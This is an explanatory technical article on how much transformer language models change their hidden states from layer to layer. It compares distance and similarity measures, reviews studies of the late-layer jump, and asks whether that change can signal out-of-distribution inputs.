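# Layer-to-layer change in transformer language models, and whether unfamiliar inputs keep changing in the late layers

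## Layers, hidden states and what counts as an unfamiliar input

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It has a series of layers (32 in the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, 48 in OpenAI's older GPT-2 XL), and each layer revises a list of numbers that the network holds for each piece of the text. These revisions range from large to very small, depending on the layer, and their size may also depend on the text. Does a model keep changing these numbers in the late layers when an input is unfamiliar, but stop earlier when the input is familiar?

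In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that, for arithmetic, change in the late layers became small on problems like the training set but stayed large on others. They named this pattern early stabilisation. If it held generally, the late layers could be used to detect, with little computation, when a model has been given an input it cannot handle. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "unfamiliar" means and what it means for change to "stop", and researchers use both words in several ways.

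### Tokens, hidden states and sublayers

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Llama 2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The network looks up a vector for each token, often a few thousand numbers long, and passes these vectors to the first layer. The hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. Here h_0 is the starting vector, h_l is the hidden state after layer l, and h_L is the hidden state after the last layer. The output layer turns h_L at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

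Each layer has two sublayers, which *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes in full. The attention sublayer carries information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each position separately, using the same parameters for all of them. In "the river bank", for example, attention can add information from "river" to the vector at "bank", and the feed-forward sublayer then processes that combined vector on its own.

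What a layer computes does not replace the hidden state. The network adds it. In the notation of Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*:

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

The term f_l(h_(l-1)) is the update, everything that layer l contributes. (Because attention draws on other positions, h in this equation stands for the states at all positions together.) Applying the equation again and again gives the last hidden state as one long sum:

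h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_L(h_(L-1))

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer with a small update therefore leaves the state almost unchanged. If a hidden state has length 100 and the update has length 1, the new state lies one unit from the old one, and its direction has turned by at most 0.6 degrees. If each layer replaced the state instead of adding to it, a layer whose output was close to zero would erase what the earlier layers had computed.

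### Pre-layer normalisation

Most current language models normalise the vectors before each sublayer, a design known as pre-layer normalisation. The sublayer receives a rescaled copy of the running sum, and the sum itself stays as it is. For a vector v whose entries have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the operation is

LayerNorm(v) = γ · (v − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are a learned scale and shift. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the vector (2, 4, 6) becomes roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and so does (20, 40, 60). A sublayer therefore gets the same input however long the hidden state has grown. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps, which in the numbering used here are:

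a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_(l-1)))

m_l = FeedForward_l(Norm(h_(l-1) + a_l))

h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

The update f_l is thus a_l + m_l. The original transformer normalised after the addition, so each layer rescaled the whole sum, and the difference between two neighbouring states was not only what the layer had added. Xiong and colleagues showed that the newer arrangement can train without the slow warm-up stage that the older one needs.

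In the newer arrangement, later layers tend to turn the running sum less at the start of training. Csordás and colleagues explain that every sublayer's output then has the same expected length, because its input is normalised, while the sum it is added to keeps growing. Suppose, as an idealisation, that every update has length 1 and is at right angles to the sum so far. After 4 updates the sum has length 2, and the next update turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 updates the sum has length 8, and the next update turns it by about 7 degrees. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, works against that.

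Hidden states do grow across layers in trained models. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes their mean and variance as rising, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that the rise can be exponential. Some newer families, such as OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, also normalise sublayer outputs, which keeps the magnitudes more regular. The residual equation still holds for them, with the second normalisation included in f_l.

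The architecture therefore produces, by default and on any text, a relative change that roughly shrinks with depth. This change is evidence about familiarity only when someone compares two kinds of text at the same layer.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model usually learns in at least two stages. In pretraining, it adjusts its parameters to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) report in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* that two of the Pythia models went through 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 360 problems from MultiArith, a collection of 600 primary-school word problems. They ran 10,000 steps of eight problems each, so they used each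 problem about 220 times.

The difference in scale gives "training data" two very different meanings. Fine-tuning may also alter how a model uses its layers, so a depth pattern in a fine-tuned model may not have existed before fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues tested models on puzzles about family relations. In models that had only been pretrained, they found limited signs that harder puzzles drew on more layers. The signs were clearer in models they had fine-tuned on the puzzles.

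### Three ways for a computation to settle

The vector settles when, from some layer onward, h_l stays close to h_(l-1) by a stated measure of distance or angle.

The logit lens applies the output layer directly to an intermediate hidden state, which treats the remaining updates as if they summed to zero. A decoded prediction has settled when this already gives the full network's prediction. Definitions can differ in how much of the prediction must stay fixed. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) uses "saturation layer" for the layer after which the top-ranked token never changes, and extends the term to lower ranks. In its example, the top-ranked token is final from layer 44, the second-ranked from layer 45 and the third-ranked from layer 46.

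In the third sense, a computation has settled once removing the later layers does no harm. Removing layer l means setting its update to zero and passing h_(l-1) straight to the next layer. This also changes the later terms of the sum, because every later layer receives a different input and computes a different update.

A small update can matter a great deal. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) found that layer 16 of the open model OLMo hardly changes the direction of the hidden state, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. The paper attributes this to a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a slight modification. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) still infers redundancy from similarity, classing layers as idle when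 their input and output are more than 95% similar. The OLMo result is a good reason to treat "idle" as a description of how little the vector changes, and to test separately what removing the layer does.

The hidden state can also keep changing after the answer has settled. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, decoded every layer of Microsoft's 32-layer Phi-2 on multiple-choice humanities questions. Accuracy was near chance at first, began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. The match between the model's confidence and its accuracy worsened until about layer 28, then improved until layer 31. The last layers were therefore still correcting the probabilities after accuracy had stopped improving. Shibata and colleagues found that the hidden-state vector changed direction sharply in the final layer, even in LayerSkip, a Llama-based model trained to predict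 the next token from its middle layers as well.

A network can also do without any one of its middle layers even though its prediction is far from formed at that depth. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on the top-ranked token, and the middle layers were the easiest to remove. But predictions decoded from those layers were still spread over many tokens.

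Whether a layer can be skipped without harm also depends on which predictions are measured. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and saw almost no effect on the predictions for later tokens, but the same layers were important for the token being predicted at that moment.

### What "unfamiliar" can mean

Researchers in this field call an input in-distribution (ID) if it resembles a reference set and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. They choose the reference set themselves, and their choices have little in common.

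One way to define unfamiliar inputs is by comparison with the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues use MultiArith problems held out from fine-tuning as their ID inputs. In a typical one, a boy fills five bags with cans on Saturday and five more on Sunday, with four cans in each bag, and the model must find the total. Their OOD inputs include precalculus problems, but also one in which someone has 30 bottle caps and loses 26. The bottle-cap problem is easier than the ID example and counts as unfamiliar only because it comes from a different collection.

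They also wanted assurance that the OOD problems were new to the base models. The dates support this for GPT-2 XL, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and two of the main OOD sets, MATH and GSM8K, appeared in 2021. Meta did not disclose Llama 2's pretraining data, so for that model the researchers counted a dataset as OOD if the base model could not solve it. Llama 2 got 6 of 1,187 algebra problems right, and 13 of 395 in AddSub, a set of elementary additions and subtractions. This criterion is weak because a model can fail at a kind of problem that was common in its training data. Llama 2's pretraining text very likely included something like AddSub's simple subtraction stories.

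Rarity in pretraining is a different property, and it can describe words or tokens as well as whole texts. The uncommon word "circumnavigate" reaches the network as several tokens, as Lad and colleagues note, and each of those tokens may be common. The tokens a model predicts can also be rare. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorts predicted tokens by frequency, so it doesn't show how the layers respond to a rare word in the input.

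A text is memorised if the model can continue it word for word. Many models can do this with the opening of Genesis, but not with a paragraph that someone wrote this morning, even if its vocabulary is plain. Scrambling a text instead makes its word order unfamiliar. For example, "up cans how pick he many did" contains only common words, but almost no document has them in that order.

Finally, a researcher can define a class and call everything outside it OOD. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) uses non-toxic conversations, ordinary messages and plain tweets as reference classes, and treats toxic conversations, spam and ironic tweets as the corresponding OOD inputs. Irony and abuse are common on the web, and Saghir says explicitly that OOD here means unlike the reference and does not imply that the inputs were absent from pretraining.

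A text can be familiar to a model in some ways and unfamiliar in others. For example, a prize-draw message that thousands of websites have copied uses common words in their normal order, and a large model may well have memorized it. Yet the message is OOD relative to both ordinary text messages and MultiArith. Shuffling its words removes the familiar order and produces a text the model is unlikely to have memorized, but leaves the frequency of every word unchanged.

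### Scoring a ranking: AUROC

To compare the two groups, researchers usually reduce each input to one score, such as its average change between layers, and ask whether OOD inputs tend to score higher. The common yardstick is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input scores higher than a randomly drawn ID input, with a tie counting as half. With three inputs in each group there are nine pairs to check:

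| ID scores | OOD scores | Pairs in which OOD is higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 7 | 4 of 9, plus one tie | 0.50 |

In the first row, only one pair is out of order, with an OOD score of 3 and an ID score of 4. The second row swaps the groups, which reverses the ranking. The score still separates the groups equally well, but a detector that flags high values would flag the familiar inputs. Negating the score would bring the figure back to 0.89. But someone who does this after looking at the labels has measured how separable the groups are and has given up the prediction that unfamiliar inputs change more.

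Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but groups with an AUROC of 0.5 can still differ. In the third row, the OOD scores are far more spread out than the ID scores. AUROC does not reflect this because it depends only on which score in each pair is higher. For the same reason, doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves AUROC unchanged.

Real reversals are usually milder than the one in the table. In the test on ironic tweets, Saghir scored each input by its distance from the ID reference, using features of how the hidden states change across layers, and obtained an AUROC of 0.435. On the whole, the score ranked the ironic tweets as slightly more ordinary than the plain ones, when it should have ranked them as more unusual.

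## Ways to measure the change from one layer to the next

To rank inputs by how much their hidden states change, researchers have to reduce each change to a single number. Each change is a vector with thousands of entries, and the usual ways of summarising it can give different results for the same layer. For instance, if a layer doubles every hidden state, the Euclidean distance between the old and new states is large, but the cosine distance is zero because their direction is the same.

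### Length and direction

Write h for the state that enters a layer, h′ for the state that leaves it and Δ = h′ − h for the update. The simplest measure is the Euclidean length of the update,

‖Δ‖ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ_d²)

where d is the number of coordinates. It takes no account of how long h already was. Wang and colleagues plotted this quantity for their arithmetic problems, though the formula they give divides the sum of squares by d before taking the root. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, where d is 4,096, that makes every value 64 times smaller. The division does not affect comparisons within one model, but it matters to anyone who sets their curves beside another paper's.

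The relative change, ‖Δ‖/‖h‖, is the length of the change divided by the length of the incoming state. Curth and colleagues used it in their puzzle experiments, along with the cosine of the angle between Δ and h. The cosine is positive when a layer reinforces the state, zero when it adds something at right angles to the state, and negative when it cancels part of it.

Cosine similarity compares the two states themselves:

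cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine similarity of two hidden states, h and h′, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Some papers use 1 − cos(h, h′), so that larger values mean more change. Saghir calls this churn. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, call it Block Influence and use it to decide which layers to keep when shrinking a model. Angular distance is the angle between h and h′ divided by π, or arccos(cos(h, h′))/π. It runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions.

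As an example, the state h = (3, 4) has length 5. An update of length 1 can be parallel to h, as (0.6, 0.8) is, or perpendicular to it, as (−0.8, 0.6) is. The same updates can also be added to a state ten times longer.

| Incoming state | Update | Length of update | Relative change | Cosine | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | parallel | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | perpendicular | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.063 (11.3°) |
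| (30, 40) | parallel | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| (30, 40) | perpendicular | 1 | 0.02 | 0.9998 | 0.006 (1.1°) |

Euclidean length and relative change are the same for the parallel and perpendicular updates, although only the perpendicular update changes the state's direction. Cosine and angular distance do not detect the parallel update, even though it lengthens the first state from 5 to 6.

Making the state ten times longer divides the relative change and the angle by about ten. But it divides 1 − cos(h, h′) by almost 100, because for small angles this quantity is proportional to the square of the angle. When the changes in late layers are small, a plot of cosines therefore looks much flatter there than a plot of angles. Even a cosine as close to 1 as 0.98 corresponds to a turn of more than 11 degrees.

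Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, chose cosine because the lengths of hidden states vary so much across layers. They argue that a measure sensitive to length would count a change of scale as a change in what the state represents. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, point out that pre-layer normalisation makes the next layer's computation depend far more on the state's direction than on its length. This favours angles if the aim is to measure change in what the next layer receives. Length still has a delayed effect, because later updates change the direction of a longer state less.

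None of these methods measures how much a layer's output would change if its input were slightly different. That depends on the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs.

### Comparing whole sets of states

Two other measures describe what a layer does to a set of texts. Put the states of n texts before the layer into the rows of a matrix X and the states after it into the rows of Y, then subtract the mean of each column. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, as

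CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is high when texts that had similar states before the layer still have similar states after it.

A measure cannot distinguish two sets of states that differ only by a transformation to which it is invariant (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023). CKA does not change when a layer rotates all the states together, multiplies them all by the same factor or adds the same vector to each. Suppose four texts have the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a layer rotates each by 90 degrees. The cosine between each text's old and new states is 0, but the CKA between the two sets is 1. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between two models.

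CKA also cannot be computed for a single text, as Goel and colleagues note, because it subtracts a mean across examples. AUROC requires a score for each input, so it cannot be calculated from CKA. Researchers can at most compute one CKA value for the familiar texts and another for the unfamiliar ones.

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, or PWCCA, begins with a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns, chosen to correlate as strongly as possible across the texts. Further pairs follow, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, then

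PWCCA(X, Y) = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨zᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here zᵢ is the i-th weighted sum from X and xⱼ is X's j-th column, so directions that account for more of X get more weight. If a layer applies the same invertible linear map to every state, all the correlations are 1, and so is PWCCA, even if the map stretches one coordinate a thousandfold and shrinks another.

Using too few texts has the same effect. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many coordinates as there are examples. PWCCA's weights are not invariant in this way, but the correlations it averages are all 1 when there are so few examples. Usama and Jung used 512 texts, and each state in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 4,096 coordinates, so PWCCA would be 1 for practically any two layers.

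CKA would still vary, but the standard formula inflates it. For two matrices of independent random noise with n rows and d columns, it gives about d/(d + n), which is 0.89 for 512 texts and 4,096 coordinates. Usama and Jung call two layers highly similar when their CKA is at least 0.8. In that Llama model, all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers reach this threshold, but so do 376 of the 465 other pairs. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions than noise does, so the inflation should be smaller, though it is hard to know by how much. *Network of Theseus* (2025) found a CKA of 0.98 between blocks of a trained GPT-2 Large and blocks of a GPT-2 Small that still had random weights.

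Debiased versions leave out each text's similarity with itself. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to the states raised the standard score but not the debiased one. Even a corrected estimate can depend on the data. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) showed that the bias of a popular estimator grows with the number of dimensions along which the states really vary, and this number may differ between familiar and unfamiliar texts.

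### Distance from a reference set

Mahalanobis distance tells how far a state lies from the centre of a reference set, scaled by how much the set varies in that direction. Wang and colleagues fit a mean μ_l and a covariance matrix Σ_l to the ID states at each layer, and use the squared distance:

D_l²(h) = (h − μ_l)ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (h − μ_l)

Suppose the reference states are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate, 1 along the second and no correlation between them. The states (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally far from the centre in Euclidean terms, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 100. The adjacent-layer measure is

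|D_l²(h_l) − D_(l-1)²(h_(l-1))|

and its average over all layers is the TV Score.

This measures the change in how unusual a state is, which can differ a lot from how far the state moves. If the reference stays as above and a state jumps from (10, 0) to (−10, 0), the state has moved 20 units but the measure is zero. A state that does not move can get a high value if the reference states move away from it. The distance is squared, so moving from 10 to 11 standard deviations from the centre adds 21, while moving from 0 to 1 adds 1. Inputs far from the reference set can therefore look volatile just because they are far away.

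The formula also uses the inverse of Σ_l, but a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than coordinates has no inverse. MultiArith has far fewer problems than a Llama 2 state has coordinates. Saghir, who adapted the TV Score for other tasks, reports that the released code handles each coordinate separately. It divides each squared deviation by that coordinate's variance, then takes the Euclidean length of the resulting list. The usual diagonal version of Mahalanobis distance adds the entries instead. For a state one standard deviation from the mean in all 4,096 coordinates, the usual version gives 4,096 and the released one gives 64. The released version also gives more weight than the usual one to the few coordinates with the largest deviations.

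### Averaging over tokens

To give a whole text one score, researchers have to combine its token positions. Wang and colleagues average the states of all the output tokens at each layer and measure how that average changes. Suppose a text has two tokens, whose updates are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The average update is (0, 0), so the measured change is zero although both tokens moved by 1. Measuring the length of each token's update first and then averaging the lengths would give 1.

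Averaging the token states before measuring the change never gives a larger Euclidean length than measuring each token's change and averaging the lengths, and the gap can widen as texts get longer. If T tokens receive updates of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the average update has length 1/√T, which is 0.5 for 4 tokens and 0.1 for 100. Real updates point partly in the same direction, which weakens the effect. But a long solution could still appear to change less than a short one even when every token in both changes by the same amount.

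Saghir and Goel and colleagues compute the cosine for each token before averaging, so opposite updates cannot cancel. Curth and colleagues report both the average over the prompt and the value at its final token. The final token is the natural place to check whether a prediction has settled. But a measurement there depends on one token, so results may differ between prompts that end in a question mark and prompts that end in a digit.

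### Norms that grow with depth

Adding an update to a state changes its squared length as follows:

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · Δ + ‖Δ‖²

The last term is never negative, so the state gets longer unless the update points backwards far enough to offset this term. Even the perpendicular update in the table lengthens (3, 4) from 5 to about 5.1. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that updates tend to align with the state, since each layer computes its update from it. In its experiments, norms in standard models were up to 120 times those in a redesigned version.

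In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the state has been known since 2023 to grow by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, which compounds to nearly a fivefold increase over 36 layers. One explanation is that layers receive only normalised copies of the state, so it is easier for them to outweigh something already there with slightly larger additions than to cancel it by writing its exact opposite.

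Later work found that the norm also grows in newer models, though at different rates. Across the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the norm rose by a factor of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found growth at the final token in versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia. Goel and colleagues saw little growth over the first 60–70% of layers and then a steep rise. *LayerRoPE* (2026) suggests that the growth may be useful because the norm could encode a state's depth in the network.

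If every layer changes the state by the same relative amount while the state's norm grows fivefold, the Euclidean length of the update also grows fivefold. A late rise in update length is therefore weak evidence that the late layers are doing more. Similarly, if unfamiliar inputs have states with larger norms at some layer, their updates there can be longer even when the relative change is the same. Relative change has the opposite bias, because it tends to shrink as the state grows.

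### Massive activations

A few coordinates at a few token positions can be thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value above 100 that is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. The massive values were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared in layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrank.

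One such value can hide a change in all the others. If a state has one coordinate at 2,600 and the other 4,095 at 0.5, and a layer flips the sign of every coordinate except the large one, the relative change is only about 0.025 and the cosine is 0.9997. When a late layer shrinks the large coordinate, the Euclidean length of the change is very large whatever the text is about, even if the other coordinates barely change. Averaging the states over T tokens first divides this contribution by T, so it is larger for short texts.

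When Sun and colleagues set four of these values to zero in Llama 2, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual averages instead made almost no difference, so their exact values carry very little information about the text. Similarly, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that once the massive values had emerged in Qwen3-4B, the whole state at the affected token kept almost the same length and direction through the middle layers and across different inputs.

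Leaving out the first token does not solve the problem in every model. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B has massive activations at the special marker at the beginning of a text, or at the first full stop if there is no marker. McClendon and colleagues therefore locate the affected position by the size of its values. If most of the familiar texts contain a full stop and many of the unfamiliar ones don't, the two groups may differ in late change for that reason alone.

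### Shared directions and the final normalisation

Hidden states from different texts often point partly in the same direction. Schulte and Rügamer compared final-token states across prompts and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Suppose a state is the sum of a shared part, (100, 0), and a part specific to the text, and a layer changes the specific part from (0, 10) to (0, −10). The cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer is 0.98, but it would be −1 if the shared part were subtracted first.

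Researchers usually estimate the shared part by averaging over many texts, and they have to choose which texts to include. Subtracting an average of only familiar texts removes what those texts share, but unfamiliar texts may keep a shared offset of their own, which again inflates their cosines.

After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more before the output layer, and some software returns the last hidden state only in this normalised form. This can make the last layer appear to change the state when it doesn't. For example, if the last layer adds nothing to the state (30, 40), many recent models still divide the state by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives about (0.85, 1.13). The length falls from 50 to 1.4, so the measured relative change is 0.97 even though the layer did nothing. The normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor,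 which can change the state's direction and therefore the cosine. Schulte and Rügamer leave the last layer out of most of their plots for this reason. In a study of late change, it is better to keep the last layer and take its output before the normalisation.

### What a fair comparison has to report

Published studies make these choices in different ways:

| Study | Measure | Tokens | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
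| Wang and colleagues | length of update, with the sum of squares divided by d | output | average the states, then measure |
| Curth and colleagues | relative change | final prompt token, or whole prompt | measure each token, then average |
| Saghir | 1 − cosine | input, without the last token | measure each token, then average |
| Goel and colleagues | cosine | whole sequence | measure each token, then average |
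| Usama and Jung | 1 − cosine, CKA | input | average the states, then measure |

A comparison of familiar and unfamiliar texts is more informative if it includes both a measure that depends on vector length and one that does not. If the groups differ in update length but not in angle or relative change, the difference is probably due to the scale of their states. Readers also need to know whether the researchers centred the states, which texts they used to compute the mean or covariance, and whether they took the last state before or after the final normalisation.

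Whether a study measures input or output tokens affects how its ID and OOD groups differ. Input tokens come from the dataset. Wang and colleagues measured output tokens, which the model generates, so their groups differ in what the model wrote as well as in the problems it received.

Text length can affect the results even when each token is measured separately. Saghir cut the same texts to five lengths between 32 and 512 tokens. Two features that describe attention's share of each layer's output had absolute correlations with length of 0.63 and 0.71. To compare groups fairly, Saghir sorted texts into up to ten bins by token count and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin that contained both. Excluding the other bins can discard many texts. In the spam analysis, only 30% of the usable inputs remained, so the matched result applies to the lengths that spam and ordinary messages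 share.

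## The size of the change at each depth on ordinary text

On ordinary text, most transformer language models turn the hidden state sharply in the first layer, by small and fairly even amounts through the middle layers, and sharply again at or near the last layer. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured these angles in the Pythia models, using text from web pages. In the 410-million-parameter model, the first and last layers each turned the state by close to 90 degrees.

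Liu and colleagues then looked for tokens whose vectors stop changing early, because simple inputs should need fewer layers if each layer builds a more abstract description than the one before. They sorted the tokens into two clusters by the shape of their trajectories. About 99.6% fell in a cluster near an idealised path that turns by 26 degrees at every middle layer. The other 0.4% hardly turned in the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. This looks like early stopping, but massive activations, which usually occur at the first token, would produce the same pattern. The researchers found almost no early stopping, although two coarse clusters could easily miss moderate differences between tokens.

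In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the hidden state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last layers turned it about as much as in shallower models. With a fixed threshold for "little change", more layers will therefore count as settled in a deeper model, even on the same text.

The flat middle was visible in older models too. *Deja Vu* (2023) found that in Meta's OPT models, the cosine similarity between a sublayer's input and output was close to 1 in every layer except the first, because the incoming state was much longer than the update.

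### The jump at the end

Shibata and colleagues devised a measure for the rise at the end of the curve. They define the displacement at layer l as half the cosine distance:

Ψ_l = (1 − cos(h_(l-1), h_l)) / 2

It is 0 if the direction stays the same, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for a reversal. The jump rate adds up every increase in displacement from layer l to the last layer, L, and ignores the decreases:

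ζ_l = 100 · Σ max(0, Ψ_k − Ψ_(k-1)), summed over k = l, …, L

ζ_L covers only the step into the last layer, and ζ_(L-1) also includes the step before it. Displacements in the middle layers are mostly under 0.1, so the researchers treat a jump rate of 10 or more as large.

They tested eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 100 passages from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. ζ_L was between 4.6 and 22.2 in seven of them. Gemma-7B had a ζ_L of 0.48, but its ζ_(L-1) was 12.7, so its jump came one layer earlier. Phi-2, which they examined separately, had a milder jump at the third-to-last layer. They suggest that unusual training explains these two cases but did not test this. The curves looked similar on Wikipedia articles and school science questions, which suggests that the jump depends mainly on the model rather than the text.

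The size of the jump is less certain than its existence. Liu and colleagues saw a turn of 90 degrees, which would give a ζ_L of about 45 after a flat stretch, but Shibata and colleagues found 11.2 in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The difference may come from model size, or from whether each group took the last state before or after the final normalisation.

Jumps grow during pretraining. In two Pythia models, ζ_L rose from about 1 a fifth of the way through to 10–11 by the end. In two OLMo models, it rose from 5–6 to 10–12. Jumps can also differ between models trained on the same amount of text. Shibata and colleagues trained two models with 170 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. The jump rate was 1.93 for the model trained in 20,000 steps and 7.24 for the one trained in 200,000 steps with smaller batches.

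They suspected that a large jump meant the middle layers were doing too little, and added a penalty to the training objective to suppress it:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ w_l Ψ_l

The weights w_l add up to 1 and increase towards the last layer, at a rate set by a parameter α. When the researchers penalised only the last layer, the jump moved to the layer before it. With the penalty spread over all layers and α = 1, it disappeared. These are the displacements in their 30-layer model with 3.4 billion parameters, along with the angles that correspond to them:

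| Layer | Ψ × 100, standard | Turn | Ψ × 100, penalised | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.96 | 23° | 3.74 | 22° |
| 22 | 2.05 | 16° | 2.13 | 17° |
| 27 | 1.33 | 13° | 1.11 | 12° |
| 28 | 1.43 | 14° | 0.71 | 10° |
| 29 | 2.37 | 18° | 0.40 | 7° |
| 30 | 7.58 | 32° | 0.18 | 5° |

The standard model's jump rate, ζ_L, is 7.58 − 2.37 = 5.21. In the penalised model, the displacement falls at each of the last steps, so the jump rate is zero.

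Suppressing the jump did not hurt performance and may have helped slightly. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 47.5% to 48.5% in the smallest model, from 55.8% to 56.2% in a model with one billion parameters and from 60.2% to 60.8% in the largest. But the smallest model's one-point gain came from a favourable random seed. Over ten seeds, its average gain was 0.41 points, and the standard model did better in three of the ten pairs. Pretraining was not repeated in this way for the larger sizes. After both 3.4-billion-parameter models were trained to follow instructions, GPT-4 gave the penalised one an average score of 4.67 and the standard one 4.28.

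The evidence that the penalty works by shifting change into the middle layers is mixed. Displacement rose in many of the earlier layers of the two larger models, but in fewer layers of the smallest, which still improved. The experiment does establish that good predictions do not require a large late turn. The penalised model's curve also falls in the late layers because the training objective rewarded small late turns on every text, though the same fall would be expected if its computation were finishing early.

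### Cosine similarity and speed rising together

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) followed the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The cosine similarity between successive states rose with depth, so the direction changed less and less. The Euclidean length of each update, which the paper calls speed, seems at first to contradict this, because it stayed roughly constant in the early layers and then increased, most steeply in the last third of the network.

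Both can be true because the state gets longer. Suppose an early state has length 10 and receives a perpendicular update of length 3. The state turns by 17 degrees, and the cosine is 0.96. If a late state has length 50 and receives a perpendicular update of length 6, it turns by only 7 degrees, and the cosine is 0.99. The speed has doubled, but the relative change has dropped from 0.3 to 0.12.

The direction of the updates also contributes. Curth and colleagues found that updates were nearly perpendicular to the state in the middle layers and then pointed increasingly along it. If the late update in the example is at 60 degrees to the state instead of 90, it turns the state by less than 6 degrees, because part of the update lengthens the state instead of turning it.

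There is a simpler explanation for why the cosine curve lacks a final jump. Fernando and Guitchounts read the state before each attention sublayer and each feed-forward sublayer, which gives 64 readings for 32 layers. The last reading comes before the last feed-forward sublayer adds its output, so their curves leave out part of the final layer's change. The omitted part could be large, because in the layers they measured, feed-forward sublayers changed the state more than attention did.

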